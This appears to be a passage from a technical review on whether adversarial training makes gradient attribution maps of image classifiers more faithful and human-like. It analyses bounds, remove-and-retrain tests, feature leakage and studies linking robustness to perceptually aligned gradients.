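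| Models and photographs | Pairs in the right order | After shuffling the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight conditions | 84% | 62% |
| Image classifiers (Euclidean attacks), faces | 97% | 89% |
| Image classifiers (per-pixel attacks), scenes | 87% | 77% |
| Large vision-language models, faces | 76% | 34% |

The location of the gradient values clearly matters on average. But for the image classifiers tested on faces, the score was nearly as good when the gradient did not resemble the image at all. Without the control, the 97% would have looked like strong evidence that robust gradients resemble the input.

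Alignment can also stay the same even when people see an improvement. The penalty described in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* concentrates the gradient on few pixels and does not refer to the image. Suppose a gradient has equally large values at 100 pixels, with random signs, and zeros elsewhere. If the image has a root-mean-square value of 0.5 at those pixels, the gradient's alignment is typically 0.5, the same as for noise. But a map of the gradient's absolute values would show 100 clear marks on an empty background.

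### The ART bound at its loosest and tightest

When the input moves by at most ε, the inequality behind ART limits the gradient's change to at most 2D + ε, where D is the largest distance between the gradient and the input within that range. A linear logit with weights (3, 4) has the gradient (3, 4) everywhere, so its instability is zero. At the input (0, 1), the gradient differs from the input by (3, 3), a distance of 4.24. If ε is 0.1, moving the input directly away from the gradient increases that distance to 4.34, so D is 4.34 and the bound is 8.8. This bound rules out almost nothing, because two vectors of length 5, the length of this gradient, can never be more than 10 apart.

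A smaller ε hardly helps. As ε shrinks to zero, the possible change in any smooth network's gradient also shrinks to zero, but the bound for this classifier only falls to 8.5.

Large images make the problem worse. If the image has length 194 and the gradient has length 1, they are at least 193 apart and the bound is at least 386, although two gradients of length 1 can differ by at most 2. Rescaling the image and gradient to length 1 removes this mismatch, but in the linear example the bound is still about 1.55 out of a possible 2, so the old and new gradients could point more than 90 degrees apart.

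*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a useful contrast. It concerns a variant of Integrated Gradients, and its bound depends on how fast the model's output and gradient can change, without comparing either with the input. For a perturbation η and a path of length |Γ| from the baseline, the main part of the bound is

(L_f + ½ L_g |Γ|) ‖η‖

where L_f and L_g are the greatest rates of change of the output and the gradient. A second part covers changes in how the method divides the output among the features. For the linear logit, L_f is 5 and both L_g and the second part are zero, so a perturbation of 0.1 can change the attribution by at most 0.5. The bound also shrinks to zero with the perturbation. Unlike the ART inequality, however, it ignores terms of order ‖η‖² and needs a gradient without sudden jumps, which a ReLU network does not have.

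The ART bound is exact for ½‖x‖², whose gradient equals the input. D is then zero, and moving the input by ε moves the gradient by exactly ε, which is the bound. If a network uses this function as the logit of every class, each logit's gradient equals the image, but softmax gives all classes the same probability, so the network does no better than chance.

| Function | Actual change in the gradient, ε = 0.1 | ART bound |
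|---|---|---|
| Linear logit with weights (3, 4), at (0, 1) | 0 | 8.8 |
| ½‖x‖², at any input | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The bound ranks the two functions in the wrong order, favouring the less stable gradient because it resembles the input.

ART's triplet loss partly prevents this. The loss is lower when the image aligns better with the correct class's gradient than with that of the strongest wrong class. If every logit's gradient aligns perfectly with the image, both cosine distances are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, so the network gains nothing from the alignment.

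The lowest possible loss is 0.13. A network reaches it if, near each training image, the correct logit behaves like ½‖x‖² plus a constant and the strongest wrong logit like −½‖x‖² plus a constant. The correct class's map is then a copy of the whole photograph, with bird, branch and sky, and the wrong class's map is its negative. The maps differ only in sign, and neither indicates whether the network used the beak or the background. Comparing the two classes doesn't help, because the gradient of the score difference is twice the image. The triplet loss therefore rules out maps that are the same for every class but still allows maps that do not explain the decision.

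Singh and colleagues found that ART produced higher cosine similarity between image and gradient on CIFAR-10 test images than either standard or adversarial training. This confirms that ART changed the gradients as intended, but it doesn't show that the bound became informative.

### What a paper should report

*Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) gives a clear example of how to report a bound that fails. It studies a related problem, data attribution, which traces a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it. The paper reports that a standard Euclidean analysis gave intervals so wide that they were "completely vacuous", and that it could certify none of the rankings between pairs of examples. It then measures perturbations in a space where every direction contributes equally.

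For alignment, the most important figure is the size of every error term at each image. Subtracting the error terms from linearized robustness gives the least alignment that the theorem allows. This minimum needs to be well above the random-direction baseline. For a network with a robustness of 3 and the baseline of 0.5 calculated earlier, the offset term decides everything:

| Offset term | Least alignment the theorem allows | What follows |
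|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | The gradient is far more aligned than a random one |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | About 69% of random directions do as well |
| 4 | 0 | Nothing |

The same calculation for the gradient of the predicted class must include the direction term. For ART, the corresponding figures are D, the length of the gradients and the measured instability.

A paper should report the baseline for its own images and encoding. It should also report how well each gradient aligns with a different image, and how well it aligns when the pixels are shuffled. These controls take almost no extra compute because they reuse gradients the researchers have already calculated.

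Getting results under a second encoding also takes little work. Researchers can follow Kindermans and colleagues and adjust the first layer's biases instead of retraining. In a convolutional network, they also have to shift the padding around the image. Retraining on the new encoding is a different test, because it may produce a different network. If a conclusion holds for pixels from 0 to 1 but not after the average colour is subtracted, it is about the encoding.

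Finally, medians should be shown alongside the values for individual images. Suppose three images have robustness values of 1, 2 and 3 in one network, with alignments of 3, 2 and 1. In a second network, all six numbers are twice as large. Both medians double, although in both networks the most robust image is the least aligned. The theorem applies to each image separately, so the relevant test is the share of images for which the lowest alignment it allows exceeds the baseline.

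## Whether robust training makes attributions more faithful

Neither high alignment nor a tight bound shows that a gradient map is faithful. Adversarially trained networks have cleaner gradient maps than standard ones, but a cleaner map does not necessarily explain the decision better. Researchers cannot check a map against the right answer, because nobody knows which pixels a deep network's decision depends on.

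Blanking out the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how much the prediction worsens is an imperfect substitute for a direct test of faithfulness. A photograph full of blank dots is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because of the dots rather than the loss of the information those pixels held.

### Removing pixels and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to get around this problem. Researchers blank out the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image, then train a new network on the altered training images. Because this network has been trained on blank pixels, low accuracy suggests that the missing pixels contained information about the label. In these tests, plain gradients and several other methods found informative pixels no better than chance.

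Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to test one assumption, that pixels with large gradients matter more to a prediction than pixels with small ones. They train a network and rank each image's pixels by the size of the predicted class's logit gradient. They then make two copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels, the other keeps only the bottom k%, and all other pixels become zero. Finally, they train a new network of the same architecture on each copy and compare the test accuracies:

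DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

If the top pixels give 70% accuracy and the bottom ones 50%, the score is 20 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative.

| Dataset | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two hidden layers, fully connected | Positive | Positive, and 10–30 points higher at k = 10% |
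| Fashion-MNIST | Two hidden layers, fully connected | Mostly no better than a random ranking | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (80,000 photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

Training against larger perturbations raised the scores further on all four datasets. The pattern also held for three other convolutional architectures. At k = 20%, their scores were about −5, 2 and 1 points after standard training and about 15 after adversarial training.

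This is good evidence that the gradients of robust networks highlight informative pixels. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the accuracy is measured on retrained networks, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes these networks rely on the same features as the original. When they skipped the retraining, the fully connected networks with standard training also passed the test.

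The pattern of blanks can also reveal the label. Suppose a network's map always has its highest scores in the top-left corner for cats and in the top-right corner for dogs. A new network could learn the label from which corner still has pixels, whatever those pixels contain. The map could then get a high DiffROAR score even if the original network never used the corners. Robust networks may benefit from this effect, because a gradient that traces the object leaves an object-shaped pattern.

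### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Shah and colleagues therefore made a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew the relevant part of every image. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a fixed pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

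Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the line pattern almost never changed a prediction. A faithful attribution map should therefore highlight only the digit. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks did this, but those of the standard networks highlighted both the digit and the line pattern.

The proposed cause is feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the relevant feature appears in other images. Shah and colleagues tested this by training standard networks on images with the digit always at the top, and the gradients then marked only the digit. On the original BlockMNIST, the maps of Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and three other methods also showed leakage. Adversarial training removed it from all of them except layer-wise relevance propagation in a ResNet-18.

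A rival explanation is that noisy gradients are left over from a network's random starting weights, as Melamed and colleagues found for directions off the data. Shah and colleagues compared gradients before and after standard training on four benchmarks and found that the trained gradients were at least ten times larger than the initial ones and uncorrelated with them. This counts against the explanation for the gradient as a whole.

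Whether leakage makes a gradient unfaithful depends on what the gradient is meant to show. A standard network has to recognise a digit in either block, so drawing the strokes of a 1 over the line pattern could well change its output. A gradient that highlights this block correctly shows that sensitivity. But someone who reads the map as the evidence for the prediction will wrongly conclude that the line pattern was part of that evidence.

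### A theorem about leakage

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. Each input has d blocks of numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal, which is y times a fixed vector. Every block also contains noise of size less than 1/(10d).

The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinite width and with both layers trained. According to earlier work, if gradient descent converges in this setting, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which makes the lowest score for the correct label as high as possible. Shah and colleagues prove that one such classifier has a loss gradient with the same length in every block of the first half and zero in the second half. The proof does not show that training must reach this classifier, but standard networks with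 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

Suppose there are ten blocks, each a single number, and no noise. Up to a constant factor, and as long as the sum lies between −1 and 1, the classifier in the theorem is

S(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

If the signal is in the third block, the gradient is still equally large in all five.

For adversarial training there is only a conjecture. Shah and colleagues propose that it leads, again up to a constant factor, to

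S(x) = Σ over i ≤ 5 of [ ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1) ]

Numbers between −⅓ and ⅓ don't affect this classifier's output. If the third number is 1 and the others are 0, only the third has a non-zero gradient, so no attribution leaks to the others. Adversarially trained networks showed this pattern in experiments where each number could change by up to 0.35.

The conjecture concerns changes of almost 0.5, and the formula fails for changes that large. An attacker who can change each number by 0.45 can lower the third to 0.55, where it contributes 0.65 to the score, and the other four to −0.45, where each subtracts 0.35. The score is then −0.75, so the label flips. Replacing each term with ReLU(xᵢ − 0.45) − ReLU(−xᵢ − 0.45) prevents this, and the gradient still marks only the third number, so a threshold can still work.

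The gradient exactly measures local sensitivity in both classifiers. The classifiers themselves differ, because the one with thresholds reacts to small changes only in the block that determines the label. If robust networks work the same way, adversarial training improves their attribution maps by making the networks sensitive mainly to the evidence they use.

### Adversarial training with smoothing

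The gains are smaller when researchers test real images on the network that made the predictions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi compared standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block. A convolutional network produces feature maps, which are grids of activations, one for each filter. The smoothing block blurs the feature maps F near the start of the network, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the originals:

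F + mix(blur(F))

The purpose is to suppress sharp local fluctuations that would otherwise make the gradient unstable. The table gives the results for plain gradients on 1,000 test images per dataset, all of which the three networks classified correctly:

| Measure and dataset | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
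| Sparsity, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Sparsity, Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Output-side instability, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Output-side instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Output-side instability, Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Faithfulness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness, Imagenette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

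The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and 1 if a single pixel has the whole score. ROAD measures faithfulness by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates based on their surroundings and recording how much the network's performance falls. The attribution counts as more faithful if the fall is larger.

Adversarial training alone made the maps sparser, and more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the images. But it made plain gradients more faithful only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. The faithfulness score of Integrated Gradients rose more on the colour photographs, from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on Imagenette, but did not rise on Fashion-MNIST. Smoothing made plain gradients more faithful on Imagenette but lowered the score of Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST from 0.31 to 0.28. The comparison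 does not include a random ranking of pixels for each network, which would show how much performance each network loses from removing pixels at random.

The most surprising result is that adversarial training worsened output-side stability. This measure divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits z, and takes the largest value over nearby images with the same label:

‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

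Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the maps of robust networks can change even when the logits barely do. The apparent drawback may be partly an artefact of their measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Adversarial training makes logits change less, which shrinks the denominator. If the change in the map falls from 4 to 3 while the change in the logits falls from 2 to 1, the ratio rises from 2 to 3 even though the map has become more stable. The numerator also divides each pixel's change by that pixel's own score, so it grows when many scores are near zero, as they are in a sparse map.

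Their theoretical argument for smoothing has a similar gap. It bounds the change in the gradient for a single-layer model, whose gradient always points along the same weight vector or directly against it. Small changes to the input can alter the gradient's length but cannot move the bright pixels from one part of the map to another.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain gradient maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 without knowing which network it came from:

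| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| The map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as the most comprehensible map | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Some students described the maps from adversarial training alone as sharper but incomplete. The students could not check what the networks had used, so their ratings measure how plausible the maps seemed. They most trusted the maps from networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the standard ones.

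### When the score depends on the network or the blanks

Comparing two networks by removing pixels is harder than comparing two maps of one network. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues tested nine attribution methods on 12 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. One of their measures, Deletion, blanks out pixels starting with the highest attribution score and takes the area under the curve of the network's confidence, so lower is better. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so higher is better.

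Robust networks scored better on Deletion with every group of methods, and standard networks scored better on Insertion, apparently because robust networks are less confident. A standard ResNet-50 had an average confidence of 0.89 and a robust one 0.56. If both lost confidence linearly as pixels were removed, the areas under their confidence curves would be 0.445 and 0.28. A smaller area is better on Deletion, so the robust network would score better even if its attribution map were no better. If confidence rose linearly as pixels were restored, these two areas would not change, but a larger area is better on Insertion, so the standard network would score better. Across the networks, the correlation between average confidence and average Deletion score was 0.88.

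Nourelahi and colleagues also checked whether the maps marked the object inside a hand-drawn box. Robust networks did better with the plain gradient and two related methods. They did no better with class activation maps or with methods that cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

Covering parts of an image shows more directly than the gradient which regions a network needs. By that test, robust and standard networks did not differ significantly in how much they focused on the object, yet the gradient marked the object better in robust networks. This suggests that adversarial training brought the gradient closer to the regions a network uses, without changing those regions. The evidence is indirect, because the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the networks used the same regions, and a box around the object is only a guess at what they used.

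How researchers blank out a region can matter as much as which region they choose. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested attribution methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches by painting them black or white, by filling them with the scan's lowest intensity, or by making the transformer's attention layers skip them. The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better:

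| Map | Black patches | Lowest intensity | Skipped patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method looked almost as bad as a random map, and HiResCAM looked slightly worse. When patches were skipped instead of blacked out, the same maps clearly beat the random map. Black patches had values far outside the normal range, so the network probably reacted to the patches themselves. The order of the top two methods also changed, but the gap between them was well within the margin of error.

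Poolpol and colleagues used a single network with 57% accuracy and did not test robust training. But their result is a reason for caution when comparing scores between robust and standard networks. A robust network may react less to an artificial patch, and the score would then reflect this difference as well as the quality of the map.

### The explanation by boundary normals

If the gradients of robust models do reflect decisions more faithfully, the shape of the decision boundary might explain why. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that this perpendicular direction, called the normal, is the only one that faithfully explains the classification.

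In a ReLU network, the decision boundary consists of many flat pieces. The gradient at an image describes only the linear region around that image, so it may be perpendicular to a boundary that would exist only if that region extended further. If the nearest real piece of boundary lies in another region, its normal may be quite different from the gradient.

Suppose the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance near x. Let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary and n the normal there. Wang and colleagues state that

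‖n − ∇S(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

They conclude that networks with stable gradients have gradients close to the normal of the decision boundary. Robust networks tend to have more stable gradients, so their attribution maps should be better explanations. They also prove that, for one-layer networks smoothed with random noise, the upper bound on the gap between the gradient and the boundary normal shrinks in proportion to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

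However, robustness also increases the distance to the boundary, which is on the right-hand side of the inequality. If λ is 10 and the boundary is 0.2 away, the limit is 2. If training lowers λ to 2 but increases the distance to 2, the limit rises to 4. Robust training therefore tightens the limit only if it reduces λ by a larger factor than it increases the distance.

The inequality also treats the gradient of a single logit as the normal to the decision boundary. Suppose two classes have the logits 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 3x₁. The boundary between them is the line x₂ = 0, whose normal is vertical, but the first logit's gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Since this gradient is constant, λ is zero, and the inequality would require the gradient and the normal to have the same direction. Using the gradient of the difference between the two logits corrects this.

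Wang and colleagues estimated the boundary normal by running several attacks and taking the gradient at the closest adversarial example. On ImageNet, its average distance from the gradient at the original image was 8.48 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.41 for one trained against Euclidean perturbations. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the distance of 8.48 shows that the researchers had not rescaled the gradients to that length. Robust networks tend to have much shorter gradients, and making both gradients 20 times shorter would reduce the distance by about as much without changing the angle between them.

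A more revealing test is whether taking the gradient at the boundary improves a standard network's maps. The table shows the average share of the attribution that fell inside a box around the object, for 1,500 photographs:

| Attribution | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image | 47% | 60% |
| Gradient at the nearest boundary | 47% | 60% |
| Integrated Gradients, zeros as baseline | 50% | 65% |
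| Integrated Gradients, nearest boundary point as baseline | 54% | 74% |

Computing standard gradients at the boundary instead of at the input made no difference, which suggests that they were not poor because they missed the boundary normal. Adversarial training improved the gradients at both points equally, which suggests that it changed the boundary itself. Integrated Gradients did improve with a baseline on the boundary. Wang and colleagues infer from this that an attribution map needs information from several nearby pieces of boundary, but they accept that such a baseline may also simply filter out noise. On the standard network, SmoothGrad did just as well, at 55%.

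Some evidence favours their explanation. Within the standard network, images whose gradient was closer to the boundary gradient had better maps by two measures of localisation, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.46. By two other measures, the correlations were −0.19 and 0.07.

### A robust network is a different network

Even if a robust network's attribution map is faithful, it explains only that network. In Nourelahi and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76% to 56%, so the standard and robust versions must disagree on at least a fifth of the images. A hospital that uses the standard network cannot explain that network's decisions with maps from the robust one.

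Maps from another network may still do well in tests, as Srinivas and Fleuret found in their pixel-removal experiment, but they don't show how the standard network reached a particular decision.

The objection does not apply if the hospital uses the robust network for the diagnosis itself, but then the hospital has to accept lower accuracy. A compromise is to train on both ordinary and adversarial images. Nourelahi and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks trained this way, and both kept an accuracy of 77%. Their attributions marked objects better than the standard network's did, but not as well as the fully robust network's.

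Robust training also does not guarantee that a network relies on the right evidence. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a very stable map can still mark a misleading region, and adds a term to adversarial training that guides explanations towards the desired regions. This may teach the network to use better evidence. But Srinivas and Fleuret's argument about single logits shows that a map can also change while the network's decisions stay the same, so a map that matches the desired regions does not prove that the network uses them.

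### Other data, transformers and language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from convolutional networks and photographs. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, notes that people can often interpret the features that adversarially trained image classifiers learn, but that robust features in other kinds of data need not match patterns people perceive. Citing other studies, Cresswell warns that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful in such cases. Bank transactions, unlike photographs, contain no visible object to compare with the attribution map.

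Tests on transformers have so far addressed only related questions. Mehrpanah and colleagues studied how ordinary training affects the stability of transformers' attributions, not whether robust training makes those attributions faithful.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard language model with an adversarially trained one on two tasks. The tasks are indirect object identification, which requires the model to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, and greater-than, which requires it to complete a date with a later year. The paper uses sparse autoencoders to break each model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Attribution scores show how much each feature contributes to the model's behaviour.

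| | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Active features, indirect object | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features that make up 90% of the attribution, indirect object | 343 | 276 |
| Active features, greater-than | 563 | 360 |
| Features that make up 90% of the attribution, greater-than | 90 | 63 |

The robust model had fewer active features to inspect, but the attribution was no more concentrated among them. On the indirect-object task, 23% of the active features accounted for 90% of the attribution in the robust model, compared with 21% in the standard one. The robust model was also worse at the greater-than task, so it may have had fewer active features there because the behaviour was weaker. These counts measure how compact the explanation is. To check whether it is faithful, one would need to switch off the selected features in each model and compare the effect with switching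 off the same number of other features.

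## Whether human-like gradients and robustness bring each other about

Human-like gradients and adversarial robustness have appeared together so often that recent papers treat them as linked in both directions. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct private training images, cites earlier findings that robust networks tend to have human-like gradients and that training for such gradients can make a network more robust.

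The correlation alone fits three explanations. Robustness may make gradients human-like, human-like gradients may make a model robust, or something else, such as shorter or smoother gradients, may produce both. To tell these apart, researchers have to change one property deliberately and measure whether the other changes.

### Robustness without adversarial examples

Adversarial training might produce human-like gradients for reasons unrelated to robustness. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. Because this average changes slowly as the input changes, it is possible to guarantee that the label stays the same within a certain distance of the input.

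Researchers trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, without adversarial examples, and smoothed it with noise of standard deviation 0.5. They then changed photographs step by step to raise the score of a chosen class, limiting the total change to a length of 40. Features of the chosen class appeared with the smoothed network, as they did with an adversarially trained one, whereas with an ordinary network the photographs only became grainier. When the standard deviation was 1, a single object tended to appear, while at lower values parts of the object were scattered across the image.

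Srinivas and colleagues later found human-like gradients in networks trained with noise or a gradient penalty, so adversarial training is not their only source. The gradients became less human-like again when the networks were excessively robust.

However, the smoothing itself may have helped make the gradients look human-like. To follow the smoothed network's gradient, Kaur and colleagues averaged the logit gradient over 20 noisy copies of the input, which is SmoothGrad applied to the underlying network. SmoothGrad also reduces noise in the gradient maps of networks that are not robust. Kaur and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not settle why robustness and human-like gradients are linked.

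Srinivas and colleagues also point out that researchers use the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for different phenomena. Tsipras and colleagues examined whether the gradient at a photograph highlights the features people notice. Kaur and colleagues examined whether following the gradient for many steps produces a recognisable picture, which also depends on how the network behaves far from any photograph.

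The likeness may also be weaker than it looks in the pictures. Salvatore and colleagues took the images that a network confidently assigns to one class and compared the main ways they vary with the main ways real photographs vary. For standard networks, the overlap was no better than chance. It rose with robustness, but was only slightly above chance even for the most robust networks.

### A gradient that points to the other class

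To test the opposite direction, researchers need a definition of a human-like gradient that they can train for. Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, proposed one for tasks with two classes. They consider a gradient interpretable if it points from the input towards the nearest possible example of the other class. If the classes are the digits 3 and 5, such a gradient marks only the upper half of the digit, because the lower halves are alike. Input alignment would instead reward a gradient that copies the whole digit.

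Suppose that one linear function describes the score around an input x₁ of one class and an input x₀ of the other, and classifies both correctly. Then

ρ(x₀) + ρ(x₁) = ‖x₁ − x₀‖ × cos(x₁ − x₀, gradient)

With weights (3, 4) and a bias of −5, the inputs (2, 1) and (0, 0) have scores of 5 and −5, so each has a robustness of 1. The distance between the inputs is 2.24, and the cosine between their difference and the weights is 0.89. These multiply to 2, the sum of the two robustness values. Adding the robustness values cancels the bias, so this equation has no offset term. The equation also stays the same when a constant is added to every input, though that shift can change input alignment at will.

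The equation determines only the sum of the robustness at the two points. With a bias of −9.9, the cosine is still 0.89, but the robustness is 0.02 at (2, 1) and 1.98 at (0, 0).

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained some networks normally, some with a reward for this cosine, and some with adversarial training. For the digits and X-rays, the nearest example of the other class is unknown, so they trained an image generator to estimate it. Robustness in the table is the Euclidean length of the perturbation at which an attack makes the network misclassify half of the test inputs.

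| Data | Robustness: normal | Robustness: cosine reward | Robustness: adversarial | Cosine: normal | Cosine: cosine reward | Cosine: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two concentric spheres | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Large and small squares | 16.5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Digits 3 and 5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Chest X-rays, lung disease or not | 0.7 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

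On every dataset, adversarial training raised the cosine, and rewarding a higher cosine during training raised robustness. An attack that uses no gradients also needed larger perturbations against networks trained with this reward, so the gain in robustness did not come merely from hiding useful gradients from the attacker.

Gradient direction cannot fully explain the robustness, though. On the digits, adversarial training produced slightly more robustness than the reward did, even though the cosine was only half as large. The X-ray results show the same pattern but are weaker evidence, because those networks were only about 65% accurate.

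### Training for aligned gradients with many classes

ART also made networks more robust, but it trained them on perturbed images, so its results do not show what alignment does by itself. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, used only unaltered images. Their loss is

L(x, y) + λ Σ over classes i of [ 1 − cos(∇Sᵢ(x), gᵢ(x)) ]

The target gᵢ(x) is meant to show how the image x should change to look more like class i. Nobody knows the correct targets, so the researchers tried four substitutes. Three point from x towards a representative of the class: one arbitrary training image, the average image, or the training image closest to x. The fourth uses Bayes' rule:

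∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − ∇log p(x)

A diffusion model estimates both terms on the right from a noisy version of the image. With too little noise the two terms are almost identical, and with too much the result no longer relates to the image, so Ganz and colleagues chose a medium level. The table shows the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with and without AutoAttack:

| Training | No attack | Euclidean changes up to 0.5 | Per-pixel changes up to 8/255 |
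|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned to one image per class | 79% | 47% | 14% |
| Aligned to the class average | 81% | 47% | 11% |
| Aligned to the closest image | 81% | 42% | 8% |
| Aligned to diffusion targets | 79% | 55% | 24% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean limit | 87% | 61% | 20% |
| Adversarial, per-pixel limit | 82% | 57% | 38% |

This is strong evidence that training gradients towards such targets makes networks more robust. Raising λ also made the pictures more recognisable and the networks more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 66% accuracy under the Euclidean attack, against 46% for adversarial training. With a vision transformer, the figures were 61% and 43%. These comparisons are not quite even, because the diffusion model supplies information that adversarial training lacks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes,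 the same targets raised accuracy under attack from 2% to 25%.

It is less clear that human-like gradients caused the robustness. If rᵢ is the representative image, the target rᵢ − x is the gradient of −½‖x − rᵢ‖². A network could match the "one image" targets perfectly with logits that depend only on the distance to each representative. Such a network would be very smooth, which could make it robust whether or not its gradients looked meaningful to a person.

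A classifier's gradients can align closely with these targets without any change in its decisions. Suppose the image and every representative have the same length and are at right angles to each other. Adding a large multiple of −½‖x‖² to every logit then gives each logit's gradient a cosine of about 0.71 with its target but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The diffusion targets have no shared part that such a term could match, because their average, weighted by the class probabilities, is zero. This may be one reason they worked best.

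### Direction or length

Training for alignment may also shorten or smooth the gradient, which can raise robustness by itself. The gradient's length matters only relative to the gap between the logits, because scaling all the logits down shortens the gradients without moving the decision boundary. But ordinary training keeps the logits apart, so shortening the gradient during training tends to push the boundary away from the data.

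Ganz and colleagues note that their loss concerns the direction of gradients "regardless of their norm", but changing a gradient's direction can still shorten it. For example, removing the off-manifold part of a gradient can shorten it without changing any prediction on the data. In that case, the better direction produces robustness by shortening the gradient. They tested a simple case, with points on a sloping line and targets along that line, and accuracy under a simple attack rose from 0% to 75.5%.

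Length would be a rival explanation if the penalty shortened gradients whatever the target was. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by training towards meaningless targets. Their loss rewards similarity to a target map and penalises the gradient's length. Most of their targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, either intact or with the pixels in random order. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10:

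| Training | No attack | Euclidean changes up to 80/255 | Per-pixel changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 12% | 0% |
| Length penalty, no target | 85% | 59% | 3% |
| Scrambled maps from a robust network | 86% | 58% | 2% |
| Maps from a standard network | 84% | 54% | 2% |
| Intact maps from a robust network | 86% | 64% | 14% |

Against the weaker attack, the scrambled maps gave 89% as much improvement as the intact maps, so most of the improvement did not require a meaningful target. Against the stronger attack, they gave only 13% as much. On MNIST, scrambling more pixels made the gradients shorter but the networks less robust, which also suggests that robustness depends on more than gradient length.

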